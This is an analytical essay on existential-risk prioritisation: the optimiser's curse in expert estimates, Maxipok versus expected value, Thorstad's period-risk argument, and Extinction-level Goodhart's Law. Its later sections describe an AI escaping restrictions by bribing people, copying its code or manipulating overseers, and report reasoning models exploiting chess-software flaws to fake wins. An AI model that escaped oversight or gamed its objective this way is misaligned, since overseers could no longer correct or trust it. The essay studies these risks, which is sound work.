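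The size of the errors is also open to question, because the essay bases it on how much people disagree in surveys. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. If there is a right answer, most of those experts must be far from it. But an expert who writes "one in 100 billion" may just mean "no". Such answers widen the measured spread, but an estimate that is far too low never puts a threat at the top of a list.

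A ministry would also ask more than one expert. If twenty experts made independent errors as large as the simulation assumes, and the ministry averaged the logarithms of their estimates, the typical overestimate of the top threat would fall from about 60,000-fold to about threefold. If the experts all made the same errors, averaging would not reduce the overestimate at all. How serious the curse is for the ministry therefore depends on how far experts share their errors, which a survey of their disagreements cannot reveal.

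The essay suggests that different people's estimates probably share a good deal of error. People who are worried about AI tend to meet and recruit one another, and those who are not worried may leave organisations where the subject dominates. The essay also cites a forecasting tournament in which participants could earn money by persuading each other, yet few changed their minds. This is a reason to doubt that debate corrects errors, but it is mildly encouraging for averaging, because people who are not persuaded are at least not copying each other's estimates.

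Finally, people may not find the top risks by ranking at all. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, gives estimates for ten threats, not a hundred. The essay argues that the number of threats compared should include every one that someone once considered and dismissed, however roughly, because a different mistake could have put it on the list. People who estimate only the risk from AI have the same problem, since they are usually answering a question that others chose because AI had already ranked first.

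On the essay's account, a few early enthusiasts happened to overestimate the danger from AI, and the rest of the field adopted their estimate. Jack_S replied that several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone put a number on it. Jack_S also found the essay's account an implausible explanation of why researchers with quite different backgrounds, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics, came to share the concern.

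Later evidence can partly test whether a threat ranks first because it was overestimated by chance. If it was, further investigation should tend to lower the estimate, just as follow-up trials of a treatment tend to find smaller effects than a surprising first result. Jack_S argues that the evidence on AI has moved the other way, citing its growing abilities in hacking and in work relevant to engineered pandemics. That is a fair reply to the claim that the original concern was just noise. But these findings bear on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and we can infer much less from them about the probability that it would kill everyone.

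### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what a sensible person would have expected before seeing the estimate. When true values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

*w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior, where *w* = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*t*)²).

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the errors and *t* is the standard deviation of the true values. The weight *w* is the fraction from the earlier bell-curve model, with errors independent of the true values.

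An earlier essay by titotal, *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through this for charities. In its example, a typical charity saves no lives, and the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. For a well-tested charity, whose errors have a standard deviation of 50, *w* is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a more speculative charity, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200, *w* is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50. A speculative charity therefore needs an initial estimate four times as high as a well-tested one's to end up with the same adjusted estimate.

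When every estimate has the same prior and the same *w*, shrinking them all leaves their order unchanged. The commenter MaxReith drew this conclusion about the simulation with 100 threats, where the top-ranked threat is probably not the most dangerous and is much less dangerous than it looks, but is still the best single choice for someone who has only the ranking. However, if the ministry used the inflated figure to divide money between existential risks and hospitals, it could take far too much from the hospitals.

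Shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. In titotal's charity example, fifteen charities were well tested and fifteen speculative, with the same spread of true values in both groups. Someone who took the highest unadjusted estimate chose a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. The top well-tested charity saved nearly twice as many lives on average as the top speculative one. After shrinkage, a well-tested charity had the highest estimate 90 per cent of the time.

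Another of titotal's simulations showed the same effect with 100 threats. Half were well understood, with errors of one power of ten, and half were speculative, with errors of two. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord estimated the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. According to the essay, someone could accept those figures as raw estimates and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger, if they thought the AI estimate much less certain. This does not establish that nuclear war is the greater danger, because it assumes the same prior for both threats. Someone with specific reasons to expect more danger from AI would start with a higher prior for it.

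### A prior as doubtful as the estimate

Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks this remedy is often unrealistic. Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) accepts that the curse is a serious problem wherever people choose between projects they understand poorly. But it calls the usual remedy a "wrong-way reduction", meaning an attempt to solve a messy problem with a tidy formula that creates more difficulties than it removes. Someone who cannot reliably estimate a project's value is unlikely to know how the values of all such projects are distributed.

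The correction depends heavily on *w*, as the run with the 6.64 per cent estimate shows. On a logarithmic scale, the hundred estimates in such a run centre on roughly one in four million. About 95 per cent of their variance comes from error, so *w* is about 0.045 and the formula shrinks 6.64 per cent to about one in two million, reasonably close to the truth. If an official guessed that only half the variance came from error, *w* would be 0.5 and the corrected probability would be about one in 7,400, nearly 300 times higher. The official could not detect the mistake from the estimates alone, because the total variance can be calculated from them but not how it divides between error and real differences.

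A commenter on Chris Smith's post described how a bad prior can make using new evidence worse than ignoring it. Suppose an official wants heads and can use either a familiar coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time or any of 100 new coins. The new coins are all fair, but the official does not know this and assumes that every rate of heads is equally likely. The official flips each new coin five times. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one lands heads every time. If one does, the official, applying probability theory correctly, expects it to land heads six times in seven and so gives up the familiar coin for one that lands heads half the time.

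A defender of the remedy answered that the example relies on a fact hidden from the official, and that any method of reasoning fails when its assumptions are wrong. The defender added that a particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend, and that other ways of choosing have the same problem. For example, an official who funds everything above some threshold will also be disappointed on average. Going by instinct does not help either because, as titotal notes, a gut feeling is just another estimate that can be badly wrong.

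The defender is right that everyone needs a prior. Leaving the estimates alone means setting *w* at 1, which assumes that the panel makes no errors, and hardly anyone believes that about estimates of extinction risk. Chris Smith's objection is therefore a reason to avoid claiming to have corrected the top figure, but not a reason to take it at face value. The official with the coins could discover the mistake by flipping the chosen coin a few hundred more times, but a ministry cannot test an estimate of extinction risk that way.

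Even with charities, corrections are partly guesswork. GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it does not know whether its adjustments are correct, since it rarely observes the true values. It is harder still to say how much to reduce an estimate that isn't based on any experiments.

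Chris Smith suggests favouring projects that look good under several models, gathering more information, and strengthening society's general ability to deal with problems as they arise, but he offers no formula of his own. His critic replied that this was good advice for any uncertain choice and wasn't specific to the curse. That seems fair, but a ministry that doesn't know its own *w* may have no better guidance.

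### When the stakes are enormous

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Reflective altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that such figures are inflated by many orders of magnitude, and quotes this one as an example. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, so the claim implies that humanity's future is worth 10¹⁶ lives.

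With stakes that large, tiny errors in probability can determine which project ranks first. Suppose the ministry could spend the same money on a health programme that reliably saves 2,000 lives. To match it, a project against extinction would have to reduce the risk by only one in five trillion. No panel can tell a project that does this from one that does nothing. If the panel's lowest possible score were one in a billion, a useless project with that score would appear to save ten million lives and would rank far above the health programme.

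The correction for the optimiser's curse then matters more than anything the ministry knows about the project. Suppose a project seems to achieve Bostrom's one-in-100-million reduction in risk by removing a fixed share of the top-ranked threat. If the panel's typical error is a factor of 100, the threat is about 60,000 times less probable than it looks, and the project saves about 1,700 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the health programme. If the typical error is a factor of 10, the overestimate is nearer 600-fold, and the project saves about 170,000. Officials who disagreed only about the size of the panel's errors could therefore reach opposite decisions.

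Turning the project down could also be a terrible mistake, since the original estimate might be right. Jack_S argues that when an uncertain threat looks this important, research into whether it is real becomes very valuable, because the answer would also redirect many other people's work. Such research can settle parts of an estimate, such as whether someone could make a particular pathogen with ordinary laboratory equipment. It is much less likely to settle the probability that the resulting pandemic would leave no survivors, which the project's value also depends on.

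## Survival probability as the only target

Even if the ministry's panel could estimate the chance of extinction perfectly, officials would still have to decide whether to make reducing it their only goal. Following Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would come close to doing so. The rule is probably the clearest single objective proposed for long-term risk.

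Bostrom's reasoning starts from the size of the future, which he puts at 10¹⁶ lives. As *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) explains, he gets this figure by assuming that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. He calls it conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If that much depends on avoiding catastrophe, almost anything else an altruist could do looks small. For utilitarians who add up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, Bostrom made reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but he offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

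The rule is a form of satisficing about outcomes, because it treats every future that meets a set standard as an "OK outcome". It maximises only the probability of meeting that standard, so a ministry that followed it would never gamble humanity's survival on a slightly better utopia. But the ministry would also have no reason to protect whatever makes one acceptable future better than another, and would give up any amount of that value, short of a catastrophe, for the smallest gain in safety.

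Maxipok's target also differs slightly from survival. A permanent global dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived through it. The philosopher William MacAskill points out that a 20 per cent existential risk therefore does not imply an 80 per cent chance of survival. A panel that estimates only extinction risk is already using a proxy for Maxipok's target. The gap between extinction risk and existential risk may be widest for AI, since MacAskill thinks the human species would survive in most cases where AI takes power from humanity.

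### A safer future that is worth less

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against Maxipok on the ground that many actions could improve the long-term future without making a catastrophe less likely. They compare each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. With *x* for the action and 0 for the baseline, the action adds

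(*P*ₓ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*₀).

The first term is called the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Securing a laboratory against leaks has mainly existential impact, while a decision about the legal rights of digital minds might have mainly trajectory impact.

In their main example, small terrorist groups can use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make a degree of authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If *K*₀ is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government makes the future worse by 0.04 overall, but governments following Maxipok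 would form it.

This conclusion depends on how large the danger is and how long it would last. A world government is worth having whenever the risk it removes is greater than the share of value it sacrifices, so a 6 per cent danger would have justified this one. The example includes only this century's risk, but the loss of value is permanent. If terrorists would otherwise pose a 1 per cent danger in each of the next six centuries, and the government prevented all of it, it would remove a total risk of about 5.9 per cent and again be the better choice. The example therefore proves that following Maxipok can lead to the wrong action, but not that it often does.

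### When futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would do no harm if trajectory impact were always negligible. MacAskill and Assadi say this would follow from a premise they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does now. Every acceptable future would then have about the same *K*, so the action that raises *P* the most would also do the most for the future. Bostrom had already written that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

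Bostrom expects such a division because sufficiently good civilisations may all drift towards the best course over time. An economic argument also supports this drift. People's wants for themselves tend to run out, but a wish to do good can absorb any amount of money, so very rich descendants with even a slight moral concern might spend nearly everything on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other wishes can be just as limitless, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. One reader suggested that people who want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, would come to agree as they pooled their information. That is plausible for those people, but it does not apply to a ruler who wants something else.

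Dichotomy could also hold if a nearly ideal future were easy to reach. Suppose a hundred billion people lived happily and freely on an unspoiled Earth. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction, which suggests that goodness has a ceiling and that such a world is close to it. But most surviving societies would have to be able to reach that ceiling, and it would have to be far above the present world. There seems to be no matching limit on how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times as large is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously, and making them less bad would be valuable. MacAskill and Assadi add that humanity might one day reach about 10²² star systems. If only goodness is bounded, even a minuscule chance of filling them with suffering would outweigh any utopia, and the best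 policy might be to let humanity end, which is not what Maxipok recommends.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation that chose anything else would then achieve next to nothing by comparison. The evidence is limited and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a heavy tail. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a thin one. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, but they argue that it would not establish Dichotomy even if true, because different groups may divide the future. If a group with 30 per cent of all resources used them in the best way and the others achieved almost nothing, the future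 would be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum.

A reader objected that dividing up the future could support Dichotomy, because the successes and failures of many groups would average out. For example, if 10,000 equal groups each had an even chance of using their share well, the total would almost always be within two percentage points of half the maximum. Outcomes would indeed cluster, but Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the cluster. A reform that raised every group's chance from 50 to 53 per cent would make the future 6 per cent more valuable, which is more than the loss from the world government.

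MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone unsure whether futures are sharply divided or smoothly spread should average the two pictures, and the average is not sharply divided. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the divided picture would dominate the average if the best futures were far better in a divided world than in a smooth one. They reply that the same reasoning would let ever more extreme and less likely theories dominate the decision.

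However, Maxipok may rest on a much weaker assumption than strict Dichotomy. One commenter suggested that most permanent arrangements that predictably harm the future would destroy more than 90 per cent of its value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. The commenter also objected to calling the rule false, arguing that a rule of thumb should be judged against other rules of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi argue that some actions would be better than following Maxipok, but people who looked for them might still do worse on average than people who simply followed it.

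Maxipok is also easier to agree on. Rival governments could promise not to cause human extinction long before they agreed on which values to make permanent. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the participant OscarD observed that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than steering the long-term future does. This makes preventing extinction easier, but it also means that fewer people work on long-term steering. MacAskill agreed with that framing.

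### Whether other effects last

Even if futures vary smoothly in value, Maxipok might be right because only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Dictatorships fall and the effects of wars fade, so a 5 per cent loss might disappear within a few thousand years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this argument supports a different rule, maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. Much AI safety work would not count under that rule, because an AI that replaced humanity would continue such a civilisation.

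MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that other effects fade. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored versions. The distances between stars may make a settled system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. Even a short dictatorship could have lasting effects if the dictator used ten years in power to secure another twenty and reached AGI in that time. They think a permanent "lock-in" of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Their judgement depends on technology that does not exist yet. One reader questioned it, arguing that an AI with fixed goals would keep learning and that new evidence could change how it understood those goals.

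The case for the world government depends on how likely the 5 per cent loss is to be permanent. Suppose the loss has probability *q* of lasting forever and otherwise soon disappears. The expected loss is then 5*q* per cent, which outweighs the 1 per cent gain in survival whenever *q* is above one in five. MacAskill thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, technologically capable life would probably evolve again while the Earth remained habitable. That would make the gain in survival worth less, so an even smaller *q* would be enough to reject the government.

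### One century's risk and all the later ones

The ministry can do something about the danger over the next century or so, but Bostrom's enormous figures depend on humanity lasting far longer. Thorstad argues that people who use such figures confuse period risk, the chance *r* of a catastrophe within a single century, with cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over *N* centuries. If the danger stays constant, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Several well-known estimates put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant 20 per cent, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one century, an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten, and a chance of about 2 in 10 billion of surviving a hundred.

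Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point" is a reduction in cumulative risk, which Thorstad argues is larger than it sounds. If risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of making this century safer if later centuries stay dangerous. Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk, *r*. People who survive this century can then expect a total value of *v*/*r*, including this century. If *r* is 20 per cent, that total is 5*v*, and halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth half of *v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the total is 50*v*, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, which is again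 worth half of *v*. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century, whatever *r* is.

This makes a large difference to budgets. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its present level. In one version of their model, the programme saves a year of life for $18 to $50. Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk from all causes in every century and assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. The cost then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

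This century's risk is therefore a proxy for cumulative risk, and people could lower it without lowering cumulative risk. A ministry responsible only for the years up to 2100 could meet its target by delaying a danger until 2105, but the delay would make people safer in the long run only if someone used it to prepare. The long-term result also depends on people the ministry cannot control. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

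### If the danger soon passes

All of this assumes that the risk stays high. Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, among others, have suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils" because its technology has grown faster than its ability to manage it. If people survive this period, the risk could fall very low and stay there. Thorstad accepts that reducing risk now could be extremely valuable in that case. The table shows Thorstad's figures, in centuries of human life, for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

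| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 per cent a century | Later risk of 0.1 per cent | Later risk of 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The danger has to be short and followed by great safety. Thorstad draws an analogy with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. They should put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

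Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so far and so fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but a few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile AI. Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

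Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, thought it stranger to assume constant risk than falling risk. One pointed out that even a 0.01 per cent risk per century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times more reliable. Another argument was that a richer civilisation should spend more on staying alive. Thorstad replied that in most models humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the risk keeps falling quickly, and asked for a model that explained why it would.

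Another commenter argued that humanity has survived for a long time, so the risk must once have been low, and anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted one sudden change. On this view, a return to low risk would be no more surprising than permanently high risk. A critic answered that several plausible patterns, such as a steady rise or a slow oscillation, would keep the risk high for a long time, and the commenter partly conceded. A defender of Maxipok may only need to give the hopeful view a modest probability. Even a one-in-ten chance of the best case in the table would make the cut in this century's risk worth about 16 centuries. Thorstad maintains in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. The answer depends largely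 on a prior that nobody can check, as it does with the optimiser's curse.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every risk. This is a serious omission, because AI is one of the few proposed mechanisms that could act fast enough. Such an entity would also be a more powerful form of world government. The development that would most increase the value of surviving this century could therefore also lock in a worse future, and officials who looked only at *P* would see only the benefit.

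### A wrong objective or a Goodhart failure

The world-government example mainly shows a wrong objective. The officials know that the government would reduce the future's value by 5 per cent, but following Maxipok means disregarding that loss. They would make the same mistake if this were the only proposal they ever considered. Optimisation does not break any link between proxy and goal, so the example is not a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

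But pressure can turn this into a Goodhart failure. Most ordinary ways of reducing risk, such as inspecting laboratories or searching for asteroids, probably do very little harm to the future, so *P* is a good guide when choosing between them. Suppose that disease monitoring could cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent without lasting harm, and that only the world government could remove the rest. A ministry that stopped after the monitoring would secure 99.8 per cent of the future's possible value. If it went on until the risk was zero, it would secure only 95 per cent, less than the 99 per cent it started with. Value rises and then falls, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with *K* as the attribute that the proxy leaves out. Bostrom's description of Maxipok as a rule of thumb is therefore a safeguard, because it leaves officials free to stop before the last step.

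MacAskill and Assadi propose aiming at expected value instead, by working on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Expected value includes both *P* and *K*, so it corrects the omission, but *K* is harder to estimate. Past outbreaks and near misses provide some evidence about *P*, whereas no record could show whether a particular constitution would make the next billion years 5 per cent worse. People also disagree about what would make a future worse, and a slightly mistaken idea of value might do great damage if someone powerful pursued it hard enough.

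It is also unclear which actions would raise *P*. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, objected that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they cannot even agree whether it is safer to slow AI development or to press on and try to solve the safety problems first.

The correction for the optimiser's curse gives some idea of when an estimate of *K* is worth using. Suppose officials know that the risk is 1 per cent, and that before studying the world government they expected it to make no difference to *K*. They then estimate that it would reduce *K* by 5 per cent. If the typical error in such estimates is twice as large as the typical real difference between policies, the estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the corrected loss is 1 per cent, which exactly cancels the gain in survival. The officials should accept the government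 if the errors are larger, as they would under Maxipok, and refuse it if the errors are smaller. Switching to expected value therefore brings *K* into the decision, but with an error whose size the officials do not know.

MacAskill and Assadi also recommend that major international laws and treaties expire unless governments renew them. This suggestion depends less on knowing *K*. A world government that needed renewal every twenty years could suppress bioterrorism without committing humanity to a permanent loss, and people could judge its effects from experience. This would work only if the government stepped down when it lost the vote, and one powerful enough to stop every terrorist might also be able to refuse.

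## From a slightly wrong goal to catastrophe

A world government that refused to give up power would be dangerous partly because nobody could correct its mistakes. Many people have the same worry about a very capable AI. This worry leads to an extreme version of Goodhart's law, which Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson named Extinction-level Goodhart's Law in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). It states that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", will end in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but set out a typical argument for it to work out what sort of evidence could settle the matter.

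### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Kovarik and colleagues point out that ideas such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to define in terms of physics, so every attempt to specify them will be imperfect. An AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. But imperfections vary in size, and Wentworth's bound shows that pursuing a proxy is harmless if it is never more than slightly wrong. The argument therefore needs goals that are badly wrong about some world the AI could bring about. Developers can also avoid defining a human being in terms of atoms, because they train systems on vast amounts of human writing, from which a system can learn roughly the concept that people use. Nobody knows how well such a concept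 would apply in a world unlike any that people have written about.

A misspecified goal then gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Making as many tiny pictures of smiles as possible, for example, could mean taking much of the Earth apart, even though the pictures themselves are harmless. This part of the argument applies only to goals that always reward having more. An AI told to shut itself down immediately doesn't need more resources. An AI told to make at least one paperclip needs only a few centimetres of wire, although one that tried to be as certain as possible that the paperclip existed might go on guarding and recounting it forever. Defenders of the law can treat such goals as exceptions, which is why it covers only "virtually any" goal. But the exceptions matter a great deal if developers can find useful goals among them.

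If the disruption were extreme enough, it would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. People might also resist changes they could live through, and killing them might take fewer resources than containing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the step to extinction if the goal leaves out human survival altogether and survival competes with it for resources. The number of living people then falls to its minimum, zero. However, a goal that is badly wrong about people can still require them to exist. For example, a machine that maximised the number of beating human hearts might create a horrifying world with people still in it. As mentioned earlier, MacAskill expects the human species to survive most AI takeovers.

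How much harm an omission does also depends on the starting point. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which people value the sum of happiness and beauty, but their proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leaves them with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if they began with 3 units of each and a slight gain if they began with 2 of each. Neth proves that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if the present world has some of a feature that the proxy ignores, and every achievable world with the least possible amount of that feature is worse than the present one. Human survival plausibly meets these conditions, but many other things that a proxy might leave out do not.

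The last step is that restrictions on the AI would fail. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could promise someone a vast reward for following its instructions, copy its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a way to manipulate its overseer that nobody had thought of. Only one of these has to work. If developers had an independent 50% chance of blocking each route, they would block all four only one time in sixteen.

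The step applies to a "sufficiently powerful" agent, and an agent counts as sufficiently powerful only if restrictions cannot hold it. The step is nearly true by definition, so it gives no information about any particular system. It also leaves out the option of not building such a powerful agent.

The argument needs all four steps to be true. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 41 per cent chance. The law could still be true for some other reason, but confidence in it should be lower than confidence in any one of the steps.

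### How much pressure and how wrong a goal

Kovarik and colleagues call their law a "weak" version because extinction has to happen only in the limit of extreme optimisation. They intend it to be acceptable even to sceptics about AI risk. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation is dangerous and how that depends on the goal.

People often slide between two claims that sound alike:

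- For every misspecified goal, there is an amount of optimisation that causes extinction.
- There is an amount of optimisation that causes extinction whatever the misspecified goal.

In logical notation, the weaker claim has the form ∀*G* ∃*O* and the stronger one ∃*O* ∀*G*, where *G* is a goal and *O* is an amount of optimisation. Suppose there are only three goals, which become fatal at 10, 1,000 and a trillion units of optimisation. Both claims are true, since a trillion units is fatal for all three. But a developer whose AI can apply 500 units is in danger only if the AI has the first goal. If there were infinitely many goals and their thresholds rose without limit, the weaker claim would still be true but the stronger one would be false. To judge the danger, the developer needs to know the threshold for the goal the AI actually has, which neither claim specifies.

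Even a single goal has several thresholds. Past the first, further optimisation makes things worse, and past the second, the result is worse than not optimising at all. Extinction may come much later, or never. In the illustration based on Gao and colleagues' experiments, the first two thresholds were very far apart. A gap that wide would give developers plenty of warning, so they could improve the goal before continuing. If the thresholds were close together, developers might have no chance to correct the goal after the first sign of trouble.

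Kovarik and colleagues warn that repeated correction is not a complete answer either, because an AI that developers keep retraining on human feedback may in effect be maximising human approval over the long term, which is another imperfect goal. But this objection, too, concerns what happens in the limit. Neth acknowledges that the results about happiness and beauty are similarly restricted, since they show that maximising a proxy goes wrong in the long run but not how soon.

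The weak law has almost no practical consequences for the ministry with £1 billion. Its officials can fund vaccines, treaties or bunkers, and even their worst choice would leave them far from the extremes the law covers. The law would matter more to a permanent world government, and most to anyone building an AI that could design technologies people had never seen.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

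Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current science could not detect this danger even if it were real. A direct experiment is out of the question, and most indirect experiments require powerful AI, which would add to any existing risk. That leaves mathematical models, but it is difficult to find one that captures the argument.

They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If one person predicts that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the dispute, however well it describes the rocket. Similarly, evaluating each step of the argument for extinction requires a model with a particular feature.

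| What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| People and their welfare are made of smaller parts, and are not just labels | A world with two possible actions, "help" and "harm" |
| An agent can change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
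| There are ways round restrictions, such as other agents or copies of the AI | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

The model must also be a genuine attempt at realism, and simple enough for outstanding experts to find strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Toy problems are solvable but lack most of the features in the table. Each added feature makes a model harder to solve, and nobody can solve the real world, which has them all. There may therefore be no model that meets all the conditions. The two people arguing about the rocket would be in a similar position if nobody had yet invented calculus.

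Marklund and colleagues have nevertheless proved the theorem described earlier, in which a capable agent with a fixed proxy does much worse than a random one. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, which they set between the value of the world a random agent leaves behind and the value of a world arranged to suit an arbitrary objective.

This is more precise, but the outcomes in the model are items on a list, with no people or resources in them. The assumed gap between those two values replaces the steps about dismantling the world and killing everyone, so a critic who doubts those steps will also doubt the assumption. The theorem also covers only objectives that score outcomes. Developers can instead train a system to imitate what people do, scoring its actions directly. The law that Kovarik and colleagues propose covers both kinds of objective.

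If nobody could produce a proof whether or not the law was true, the lack of one is not evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the problem into parts that simpler models can handle. For example, an experiment would not have to simulate the end of the world to test whether agents look for ways round a restriction. Such results would not prove the law, but they could reasonably change how likely someone thinks it is.

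### From imperfect training to a limit

Maier and colleagues take a different route, starting with how machine learning works. People commonly assume that training produces a model that does what its objective rewards. Maier and colleagues call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is almost never true. A trained model falls short of the best possible one by

approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

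Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best behaviour. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. For example, a model trained on images of insects mainly on leaves may learn to detect leaves instead of insects. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

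The objective is also wrong from the start. People's preferences are vague, vary with context and often contradict one another, so there may be no single function for developers to write down. When researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a strong chess program, the models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

The argument so far establishes that there will always be some discrepancy, but it could be too small to be dangerous. Optimisation error even weakens the effect of Goodhart's law, because a partly optimised model has been under less optimisation pressure. Maier and colleagues give stopping training early as an example of this error, and later recommend it as a safeguard.

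They then claim that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" because nobody can work out the tails of the discrepancy. For the same reason, they argue, nobody can find the breaking point in advance. In their view, avoiding strong Goodhart requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal.

That requirement is stricter than the mathematics supports. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1, and that errors are independent of them and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors have the longer tail, because true values stop at 1. But an option worth 1 is more than 20,000 times as likely to score above 1.5 as an option worth 0.5, so selecting only options with very high scores picks out the best ones.

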